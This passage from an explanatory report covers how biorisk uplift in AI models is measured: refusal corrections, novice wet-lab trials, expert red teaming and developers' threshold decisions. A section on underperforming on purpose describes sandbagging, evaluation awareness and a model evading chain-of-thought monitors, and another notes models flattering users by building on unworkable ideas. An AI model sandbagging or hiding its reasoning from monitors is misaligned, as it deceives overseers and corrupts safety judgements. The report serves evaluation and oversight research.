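| C | 2 | 20 | 10 | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The model refused 44% of the attempts, but the correction raises its score by only one question in three, or 33 percentage points. The refusals on question A don't change the score because the model already had the right answer. Question C has too few refusals to outvote the wrong answer.

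GPT-6 Astra is a useful comparison because it has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model works) as GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI changed only how much the model would answer and who could use it.

| Biorisk knowledge test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score with refusals counted as wrong | 63.3% (38 questions) | 78.3% (47 questions) |
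| Score with refusals counted as correct | 90.0% (54 questions) | 85.0% (51 questions) |
| Questions added by the correction | 16 | 4 |

GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 15 points higher than GPT-6 Astra before the correction and five points lower after it, although the underlying model is the same. The uncorrected score counts refusals as wrong answers and the corrected score counts them as right, so the number of questions each model can answer probably lies between its two scores. That range is 38 to 54 questions for GPT-6 Astra and 47 to 51 for GPT-Rosalind-6. If both know the same biology, the narrower range is the better estimate for both.

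The threshold of 48 falls inside that range. GPT-Rosalind-6 would need to know the answer to only one of the four questions that the correction added to reach it. Random guesses on those four would produce at least one correct answer about 68% of the time. The model therefore probably belongs above the line, though by a smaller margin than a score of 85.0% suggests.

Uncorrected scores are also a poor guide to progress. Developers change what their models will answer, so a higher score may only mean that the developer has relaxed its rules. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused only 1.8% of the questions, far fewer than its successor. Refusals can change even after release. SecureBio repeatedly gave models the same biology prompts in the autumn of 2026, and one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November.

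### Leaving refused questions out

SecureBio instead removes refused responses and calculates the score from the rest. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *s* of the others right, SecureBio's method gives a score of *s*. Counting refusals as correct gives *s*(1 − *r*) + *r*, which is higher by *r*(1 − *s*). The difference is therefore large only when a model refuses many questions and gets many of the others wrong.

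The following invented models each take a test of 100 questions and get 60% of the answers they attempt right.

| Refused | Right | Wrong | Uncorrected score | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 | 36 | 54% | 60% | 64% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 90 | 6 | 4 | 6% | 60% | 96% |

The choice of method makes little difference for the two OpenAI models. If the questions that OpenAI's correction added were the ones each model mostly refused, leaving them out would give GPT-Rosalind-6 a score of 47 out of 56 (84%) and GPT-6 Astra a score of 38 out of 44 (86%). Both would still pass the 80% threshold, and their scores would be close, as expected from models with the same weights.

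Leaving refusals out works well only if the refused questions are about as hard as the others. A model that refuses the most specialised questions about dangerous pathogens may be left with easier ones. SecureBio may have seen this when it tested GPT-5.5 on human pathogens and molecular biology. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those they answered. This may be because they knew more or because the questions they answered were easier.

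Counting refusals as correct would not solve the problem, because a model that refused 90% of the questions would score at least 90% regardless of its ability. An evaluator could limit the comparison to questions that all the models answered, but that might leave few questions. Testing helpful-only versions of all three models would be a better solution.

Some evidence suggests that leaving refusals out gives stable results on the VCT. SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and their corrected scores all fell between about 59% and 62%. SecureBio adds that these scores do not measure how much help a user would get from the model with its normal safeguards.

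### Underperforming on purpose

Neither correction works if a model deliberately gives a wrong answer, because the mistake looks like ignorance. Testing a helpful-only version does not rule out this sandbagging, since a model that never refuses can still answer wrongly on purpose. Even a few such answers would matter if the score were near a threshold. Four would have cancelled the four questions that OpenAI's correction added to GPT-Rosalind-6's score.

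To underperform only during tests, a model has to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A long series of multiple-choice questions about pathogens is probably easy to recognise as a test. In a system card passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Awareness alone does not show that a model underperformed, because it might also lead a model to try harder, as people usually do in exams.

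Developers look for sandbagging partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, including some from partly trained versions, and had a model check them for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic considered it unlikely that a model would sandbag without mentioning it in its reasoning. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi doubts that developers can rely on this for much longer.

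OpenAI's later results support his doubts. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being detected, which makes a clean transcript less reassuring. OpenAI also found that the model controlled what it wrote in its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI saw no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it hides underperformance unprompted.

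The biological results for GPT-6.2 Astra give little reason to think it was hiding dangerous knowledge. Its scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for High, but thezvi noted small net progress on the tests for Critical and said his worry came more from sandbagging in general than from these scores. In SecureBio's exams, the model improved on virology and dangerous pathogens and got worse on routine molecular biology. Sandbagging to appear harmless would more plausibly have produced the opposite pattern. This doesn't rule out sandbagging, however, because a model could underperform less selectively.

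Developers can check more directly by briefly training a copy of the model on similar questions and rewarding correct answers. If the copy's score rises far more than such brief training could teach it, the model was probably holding back or the original test had elicited its knowledge poorly. In either case, the first score was too low. A small rise would be weaker evidence that the first score was accurate, because a model that can detect a test might also detect the training and continue to underperform.

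## Trials with novices and experts

Even a well-elicited score measures only what a model can do by itself, whereas uplift also depends on the person using it. A novice may ask the wrong question, trust a wrong answer or ruin a sample. Researchers measure the combined effect of model and user in human uplift studies. A RAND-led paper defines these as studies of how AI affects human performance "relative to a status quo", typically using a randomised controlled trial. Signature Science (2026), a contractor that designs such studies, reproduces this definition.

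### How an uplift trial works

The organisers give the same task to two groups of people. One group can use a model and the internet, and the control group can use only the internet. The difference between their results is the uplift.

Researchers assign participants to groups at random. If people chose for themselves, the most motivated might choose to use the model, and they would probably do better even without it. Random assignment can still leave one group slightly more able than another, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference in results chance is likely to produce.

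Organisers have to block AI-generated search answers for the control group, which recreates something close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

The task has to be a safe stand-in that needs many of the same skills as dangerous work. Making the components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026). Microsoft researchers designed altered DNA sequences for a study of order screening but did not make them, after a warning that doing so might be "interpreted as pursuing the development of bioweapons". Results from a stand-in leave some doubt about whether people could do the dangerous work, since dangerous viruses and bacteria may need different handling from harmless ones.

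Organisers also register their main outcome before the trial begins. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report only the one that came out well. If they measured 20 unrelated outcomes and the model made no difference, about one would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

### The Active Site trial

From June to August 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public wet-lab trial of this kind, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they were closer to OpenAI's "novice", who has a basic technical background, than to a member of the public with no science background.

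An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group with only the internet. All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots before the assignment. The models ran without the classifiers that might block requests from the public.

The tasks represented the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants worked with AAV, the harmless virus that gene therapists use. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus in cells. The trial also included a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours. They received goals but no instructions, and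 had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Two couriers collected and mixed the samples so that the scientists judging them could not tell which group each came from. After the trial, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production to match what their own staff could achieve with the small amounts of DNA available. They did this before learning who had used a model, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one group.

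The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. The table gives that result and the rates for individual tasks from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Core: cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Core: molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Core: virus production | 18% | 12% |
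| Extra: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The main comparison depends on nine participants who succeeded. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so in practice completing the core tasks meant succeeding at both virus production and cloning. If success at those two tasks had been unrelated, about 3% of the model group and 2% of the internet group would have completed both. The actual rates were higher, which suggests that successes clustered among a few capable participants. If random assignment had put one or two of them in the other group, the order of the groups could have reversed.

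Models seemed to help most with cell culture, where the model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059, where P is the chance of a difference at least that large if models had no effect), but it was significant among those who completed the programme (P = 0.025). The second result calls for caution because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. Four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time.

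The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed the step. This suggests that the model helped, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the steps are not independent. A group that gets more people started on a task will tend to stay ahead in later steps.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that treats the effects on different tasks as related, so that evidence from one task can sharpen the estimate for another. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical new task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance of any improvement. For completing all three core tasks, the same analysis produced an estimate of only 1.32, well below the nearly 3 that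 would result if the success rate rose by a factor of 1.4 at each task.

### What the trial could detect

When a trial shows no significant difference, the models may not have helped, or the trial may have been too small to show that they did. A trial's power is its chance of producing a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists.

When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would then have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed outside forecasters before the results were known: 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. They predicted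 lower completion rates but still a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues give the predicted rates as 12% without models and 27% with them.

The actual completion rate in the internet group was 6.6%. To see what the trial could detect from that starting point, take two groups of *n* people with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. Luck makes the difference between their observed rates vary, with a standard error of

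√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

With 76 people in each group and true rates of 6.6% and 22%, the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points. For an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.5 standard errors (1.64 to reach significance and 0.84 to allow for chance variation), or nearly 14 points. The exact test that Hong and colleagues used is stricter when successes are rare, so the difference must be about 15 points. The trial could therefore reliably detect a rise from about 7% only if the rate more than tripled, to at least about 22%.

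The same limit applies to the number of participants who succeeded. Five succeeded in the internet group and four in the model group, which would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result.

If a model had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would probably not have detected it. Reliably detecting a doubling would take roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as the trial had. Hong and colleagues calculated that the power was about 36% if models doubled the odds of success and 73% if models tripled them. These figures are somewhat more favourable than those from the exact test but lead to a similar conclusion.

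The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect, because a rise in completion to the planned 40% would almost certainly have been obvious. It does little to rule out a smaller effect that could still matter for safety. The 95% interval for the main comparison runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. At the upper end, about 17% of novices with models would be able to complete the core.

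### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

Some readers took the result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that a chatbot cannot pass on. Others thought the models of mid-2025 had not been good enough. SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' chatbot transcripts and laboratory notebooks to try to distinguish between the two explanations (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026).

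They concentrated on the cloning task, which begins with a step that needs no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials appeared to have requested the right ones. Only 12 produced the correct DNA, which suggested that most had failed in the lab work.

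The notebooks suggested otherwise. Many people had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 of the 60 used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used a workable method. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%.

Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit because the people who chose wrongly might also have failed in the lab. The 29 may also have been the more able or careful participants. If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the model group instead of 16%. But better advice on cloning alone could not have raised completion of the core above 18%, the share of the group that succeeded at virus production.

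Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People in the model group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those in the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with poorly worded questions. This is consistent with the perfect scores that agents have since achieved on DNA fragment design in ABC-Bench. The trial's result is therefore now a poor guide to current models. A new trial would be needed to measure how much the improvement helps novices in the lab, because they still have to carry out a correct answer correctly.

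### Novices working at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), published in the same month as the Active Site trial, had a much more worrying result. It compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and academic researchers, reported that novices with models also did better than trained experts on several of the benchmarks.

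The multiple makes the change in what people could do sound larger than it was. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, reports accuracy of about 5% without models and 17% with them, a gain of 12 percentage points that still left about five out of six answers wrong. When the starting rate is low, even a small gain can be a large multiple, so readers need both rates to judge the result.

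Models working alone often did better than novices using models. Hindustan Times reported that on the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, above the virologists' average of 22%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% alone. Some of that difference may be because the models tested alone were newer, but the novices evidently didn't get the best from the models they had.

In the study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This is some evidence of how much protection products offered at the time, but it does not measure whether the information was correct or usable.

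A smaller study of hands-on laboratory work had broadly similar results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Non-experts learned with AI guidance to modify harmless *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin, and then to purify it. OpenAI supplied the models. The laboratory says the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills in complex experiments.

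Only ten employees took part, according to *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot. Researchers can learn how people use a model at the bench from a group of ten, but they cannot usefully estimate the size of an effect. If four of five people succeeded with a model and one of five succeeded with the internet, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in ten.

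### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is that Zhang tested knowledge, by measuring how well people answered questions and solved problems at a computer, while Active Site tested skill, by measuring whether participants' cells lived and their DNA was correct. A chatbot can give a complete answer to a question, but it can only describe a hand movement. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that text did not.

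This cannot be the whole explanation, because choosing DNA pieces was also a computer task, and many novices with models still got it wrong. How researchers count success also matters. In Zhang's study, a participant could earn credit for some answers and miss others. Completing the core in the Active Site trial required success at every stage, so a participant could fail because of one bad choice despite weeks of good advice. The model group mostly had higher success rates on individual tasks and steps, which are closer to Zhang's measure.

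Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, points out that people who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. Novices may also leave out information the model needs. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment.

Participants who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture. The advice may have had little value, or struggling participants may have asked for more help, which would hide a real benefit. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but not the heavy and light users within a group, because participants chose how much to use the models.

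A determined attacker might learn to use models better than a student with four hours of training, but would also face obstacles that the trial removed, such as setting up a laboratory and getting materials. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The novice trials are best read as measuring how well ordinary people do two kinds of work, neither of which amounts to building a weapon.

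### Trials that end in a written plan

To test parts of an attack that they could never let anyone carry out, developers can ask participants for a plan and have specialists grade it. In 2025 Anthropic ran such a trial on planning how to acquire biological weapons. It treated a five-fold uplift as a sign of concern, and was criticized for not stating the baseline behind that figure.

The complaint matters because the same multiple can describe very different results. If the control group's plans scored an average of 5%, five-fold uplift would mean an average of 25%, which is still poor. If the control group averaged 10%, five-fold uplift would require 50%. At 20%, it would require perfect plans, and above 20% no model could reach it because scores stop at 100%. A developer could avoid the problem by also stating the absolute score that would worry it.

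Written plans are especially important in tests with experts. The novice trials are relevant to OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1, but the companies' higher thresholds, Critical and CB-2, concern novel threats and people with much more skill. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience thinks people with an advanced degree in biology might gain more from models than novices do. An expert can recognise and discard some bad advice.

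Anthropic's earlier exercises support this only in part. Hindustan Times reported that Opus and Mythos models helped PhD-level experts work much faster than experts with only the internet, and write better protocols for complex virology experiments. Yet every protocol contained critical errors that would have made a real experiment fail. An average quality score can hide such errors, because a protocol with nine correct steps and one essential step wrong may score highly and still not work.

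For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran team exercises with 16 participants in each scenario. The estimated saving was large, at 15 working days of effort, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Those two results measure different kinds of help. Saving three working weeks on reading and drafting helps a team a good deal if it already knows how to produce a workable design, but much less if it needs an insight that neither it nor the model has. CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a rare specialist, so the feasibility scores are more relevant to it than the days saved.

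The scores would be easier to interpret with a report from a team that included one of those specialists. If that team also scored 3, the low scores would reflect a difficult scenario or strict graders. If it scored 8, the low scores would be much better evidence that the model could not replace the specialist. The estimate of time saved also needs a comparison with similar people who do the same work without the model, since experts may misjudge how long a task would have taken them.

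The number of participants can also make a trial seem more precise than it is. Each team produces one report, so 16 people in teams of four would provide only four results for a scenario. Four reports can reveal a serious weakness or an alarming strength, but any average of them has a wide margin of error.

### Expert red teaming

In expert red teaming, specialists question a model as an attacker might and judge how much its answers would help. They have no fixed list of questions, so a virologist who gets a surprising answer can pursue it for an hour and may find a danger that no exam covers.

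This freedom also makes the results hard to compare. Each specialist questions the model differently, and one who already knows the subject can get answers that a novice would not. The usual exercise has no control group, so it can show that a model gives detailed and accurate advice, but not that a person would have done worse without it.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading safety evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the evaluators measured and which claims the measurement can support. For example, David Relman was alarmed when a chatbot answered questions he had not thought to ask. His reaction is good evidence that the chatbot offered relevant information beyond his prompts, but it does not show whether that information would have worked in a laboratory or how many people could have used it.

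Red teaming can also reveal weaknesses in a model that reduce the danger. When biology experts used Mythos to write detailed plans for a catastrophic agent, human evaluators found flaws in even the best ones. One evaluator noted steps that "would actually guarantee failure". Anthropic's evaluators also found that its models tended to encourage and elaborate on unworkable ideas instead of suggesting alternatives.

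That flattery is weak protection. It wastes the time of people who cannot recognise a bad idea, but an expert may notice it and ask for criticism instead. Developers also want to correct it for their ordinary customers. A later model that challenges bad ideas would be more useful to a vaccine designer and, without safeguards, to an attacker.

### Why trials lag behind models

Developers have shared the cost of at least one large trial. The Frontier Model Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding a wet-lab study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. The study would compare novices who had AI assistance with novices who had only the internet. Its design and funders match those of the Active Site trial, so the two are apparently the same study.

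The forum has a potential conflict of interest because its members include the companies whose models were tested. Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial and released the analysis code publicly, so outsiders could check for choices that favoured the companies.

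The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to an organiser's account published by METR (2026). By comparison, the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. The organiser considers finding skilled staff harder than finding money. Four people had to spend more than a year designing the tasks, obtaining ethical approval, recruiting participants and running the laboratory.

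A trial with experts would be even harder, because researchers would have to recruit whole teams of scarce specialists, define success for work that nobody has done before, and avoid creating the hazard they meant to study. The organiser wants work on such designs to start now because the methods will probably need several attempts.

Delay is the more serious problem for a developer. The Active Site sessions lasted eight weeks, about three times as long as SecureBio had for its whole assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra. Four new frontier models appeared during the trial. The last session took place in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and the transcript analysis followed in November. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, but Hindustan Times thought models would probably have improved again by the time that trial's results appeared.

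METR's organiser proposes to run trials about twice a year, independently of model releases. Developers would continue to give every new model the quick tests, and the trials would show how well scores on those tests predict what people can do in a laboratory. Setting up a trial and recruiting people account for most of the expense, so testing several models in the same trial would make better use of the money. During rapid change, researchers could also keep a trial open and recruit new participants as models appeared.

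Under this schedule, a model may be in public use for months before a trial reveals a problem. A company that runs the model on its own servers can then tighten the safeguards, provided it has already built and tested them. But a company cannot take back a model it has released for anyone to download, whatever a later trial finds.

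## Deciding whether the threshold has been reached

After testing a model, a developer may have exam scores, results from computer tasks, specialists' opinions and perhaps results from a trial with human participants. These often conflict, but someone at the company has to decide whether the model has reached the capability threshold, usually before a new trial could finish.

To call a model dangerous, a developer needs evidence that people could do substantially more harm with it, and to call it safe enough, the developer needs evidence that they could not. A developer that can show neither can still add safeguards because it cannot rule the danger out. Since May 2025, developers have mostly justified their biological restrictions this way. OpenAI, for example, can "treat" a model as High without having shown that it helps novices make weapons.

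In February 2026, Anthropic said it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from its models was low, because they passed most of the tests it could run quickly. But passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a large wet-lab trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models appear before such studies finish. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and rival companies to act, but its case was weak because it was unsure whether its models had crossed one.

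### How indicative thresholds feed into the decision

OpenAI uses automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", that it can repeat on every model. It sets an indicative threshold for each test in advance and checks the results with "deep dives", which include expert red teaming, wet-lab studies and outside assessments.

Before a release, OpenAI staff compile the automated results in a Capabilities Report and note anything that should affect how people interpret them. They send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders who also approve the company's threat models. The group can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may stop there. If a score does, the group also considers how sound the test was and the other evidence before deciding.

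A single score is a poor basis for the decision because small choices of method can move it across a threshold. Correcting for refusals took GPT-Rosalind-6 from one question below an indicative threshold to three questions above it. After the correction, the model passed three of OpenAI's four thresholds, Infobae reported, and OpenAI kept it at High. If a High rating had required passing all four, the model would not have received it.

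To see why the choice of rule matters, suppose each of four tests wrongly flags 10% of harmless models and misses 10% of dangerous ones, and that the errors are independent.

| Rule for flagging a model | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Passes one chosen test | 10% | 10% |
| Passes at least one of four | 34% | 0.01% |
| Passes at least three of four | 0.4% | 5% |
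| Passes all four | 0.01% | 34% |

Requiring a model to pass three out of four tests gives better results in both columns than relying on one test. Combining real tests helps less, because their errors are correlated. A model that refuses questions or underperforms in one virology exam will probably do the same in the next. A fifth exam would therefore add less than a different kind of evidence, such as a specialist's assessment of the model's plans.

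OpenAI has not published a rule for how many tests a model must pass to count as reaching the threshold. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users might get from a model, since people keep finding better tools and prompts after release. If a model might be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), OpenAI's framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes the problem or a conservative upper estimate of the model's real performance.

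### One uplift estimate, several verdicts

Even a careful trial does not produce a decision by itself. From the Active Site trial, researchers estimated that access to AI models multiplied novices' success rate on a typical laboratory task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is nearly symmetrical around 1.4 on a logarithmic scale, so a log-normal distribution describes the uncertainty reasonably well. The standard deviation of the logarithm is

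(ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.32

and the chance that the true effect is larger than some multiple *k* is

1 − Φ[(ln *k* − ln 1.4) / 0.32]

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The table applies this formula to four effects that a developer might worry about. It counts an effect as shown if its chance is at least 95%, and as ruled out if its chance is 5% or less.

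| Effect that would worry the developer | Chance that the true effect is larger | Shown? | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any uplift (more than 1 time) | 85% | No | No |
| More than 1.5 times | 42% | No | No |
| A doubling | 13% | No | No |
| A tripling | 1% | No | Yes |

Developers could read the same data correctly and still make different decisions. A developer that waits for proof of danger would not act on any of these rows. One that worries about a doubling would add safeguards if it tolerates a 5% chance of it, but not if it tolerates a 20% chance. A developer that worries only about a tripling could say that the trial had practically ruled it out.

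The tolerated probability should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. If missing a real danger is *d* times as harmful as restricting a harmless model, a developer that wants to minimise expected harm should restrict the model when the chance of danger exceeds 1/(1 + *d*). A 13% chance of a doubling would justify restrictions if *d* were greater than about 6.7. The ratio is hard to estimate because restrictions may slow vaccine research as well as inconvenience scientists, and novices might get the same help from another company's model. Even people who consider a biological attack thousands of times worse than inconvenience to scientists would need to account for these effects.

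Neither OpenAI's definition of High nor Anthropic's definition of CB-2 specifies what effect would be worrying or what probability of it would be tolerated. The calculation also applies only to novices doing harmless laboratory work with models from mid-2025. A developer deciding about a later model would have to allow for how much models have improved since then, which no trial has measured.

### A decision rule fixed before the study

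Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights have tried to specify more of the decision in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) breaks the question of uplift into separate criteria. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The criteria specify who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the study has to cover and how much damage the attack must be intended to do. Participants in the biological part of the study had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a life sciences degree. The scenarios involved attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths or grave injuries that OpenAI uses to define severe harm.

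Participants wrote attack plans with or without the model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which group they came from. Gupta and colleagues estimated separately how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve an existing one. They call uplift "material" only if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

The criteria led to different conclusions. By one measure, expert-level instructions appeared in all four domains, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A developer relying on instruction quality would also have raised an alarm about biology. Gupta and colleagues treat such a result as a preliminary signal, not a confirmed finding of risk.

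Fixing the criteria beforehand makes studies easier to compare and makes it harder for a company to choose a convenient interpretation afterwards. But a rule that requires statistical significance puts the burden of proof on those who suspect danger. The Active Site estimate would fail such a rule because its interval includes zero effect, even though a doubling remained possible. Small studies would fail most often. Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND trial with 15 teams, using models from summer 2023, that found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans (*p* = 0.64). With so few teams, the trial would probably have detected only a very large effect.

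When a company wants to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, drug regulators check whether the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of a margin chosen in advance. A developer could similarly declare a model below the threshold only if the upper end of the interval was below the effect that worried it. With a margin of two, the models would not pass on the Active Site result, because its interval extends to 2.62. Under this rule, the wide interval from a small study would count against release instead of in favour of it.

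### The decisions from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic made the first major precautionary decision in May 2025, when it activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. ASL-3 mainly addresses chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise. Anthropic later wrote that it had implemented the safeguards at reasonable cost, which makes precaution at this level easier to defend.

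OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and use a user's files and applications. The company treated it as High but said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. In August it did the same for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5. The company considered this model near the threshold, so it also ran the biological tests on a version that used more computing power to answer.

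Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds to give itself time to prepare. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift. It released the model with additional safeguards but did not conclude that the model had reached the capability threshold.

The High classification soon became routine at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI expects in its framework that most launches can reuse safeguards from earlier ones. Once those safeguards exist, classifying another model as High adds little burden, while arguing that it falls below the threshold would take work and might be wrong.

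By 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos Preview and other leading models as meeting CB-1, so the open question was whether they could replace the rare specialists described in the higher threshold, CB-2. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not. In its tests with biology experts, even the best plans written with the model had serious flaws.

It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, after the team exercises in which no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The best report came from experts on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The model saved an estimated 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, according to passages of the system card quoted by thezvi. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in another about rare earths, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.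 But the model often cited papers that were only superficially relevant and treated small variations on existing work as new ideas.

The low feasibility scores and the model's poor judgement of novelty suggest that a team would still need the leading specialist CB-2 describes. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so better software might have raised their scores with the same model.

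The evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra was more mixed. Its scores on OpenAI's own tests barely changed. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, but SecureBio found no "distinct step change" in biology. According to thezvi's summary of the system card, two leading experts judged the model weak overall at coming up with ideas for threats. This matters for the Critical threshold because an expert who wants to create a novel threat needs good ideas as well as technical help.

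OpenAI said it had "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold, whereas it had previously written of "treating" a model as High. The change could reflect greater confidence or only a different choice of words. OpenAI did not classify the model as Critical, but said it was beginning to prepare for one that crosses that threshold in biology and was developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards. thezvi doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra deserves the Critical label in biology, but is not confident of this.

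OpenAI has applied the precautionary standard to a Critical threshold before. In August 2026 it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in its next model. Readers of its biological verdicts can therefore check whether OpenAI rules out Critical capabilities, since saying only that it does not think a model is Critical would not meet the standard it used for cybersecurity.

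| Date | Model | Decision | What the developer claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
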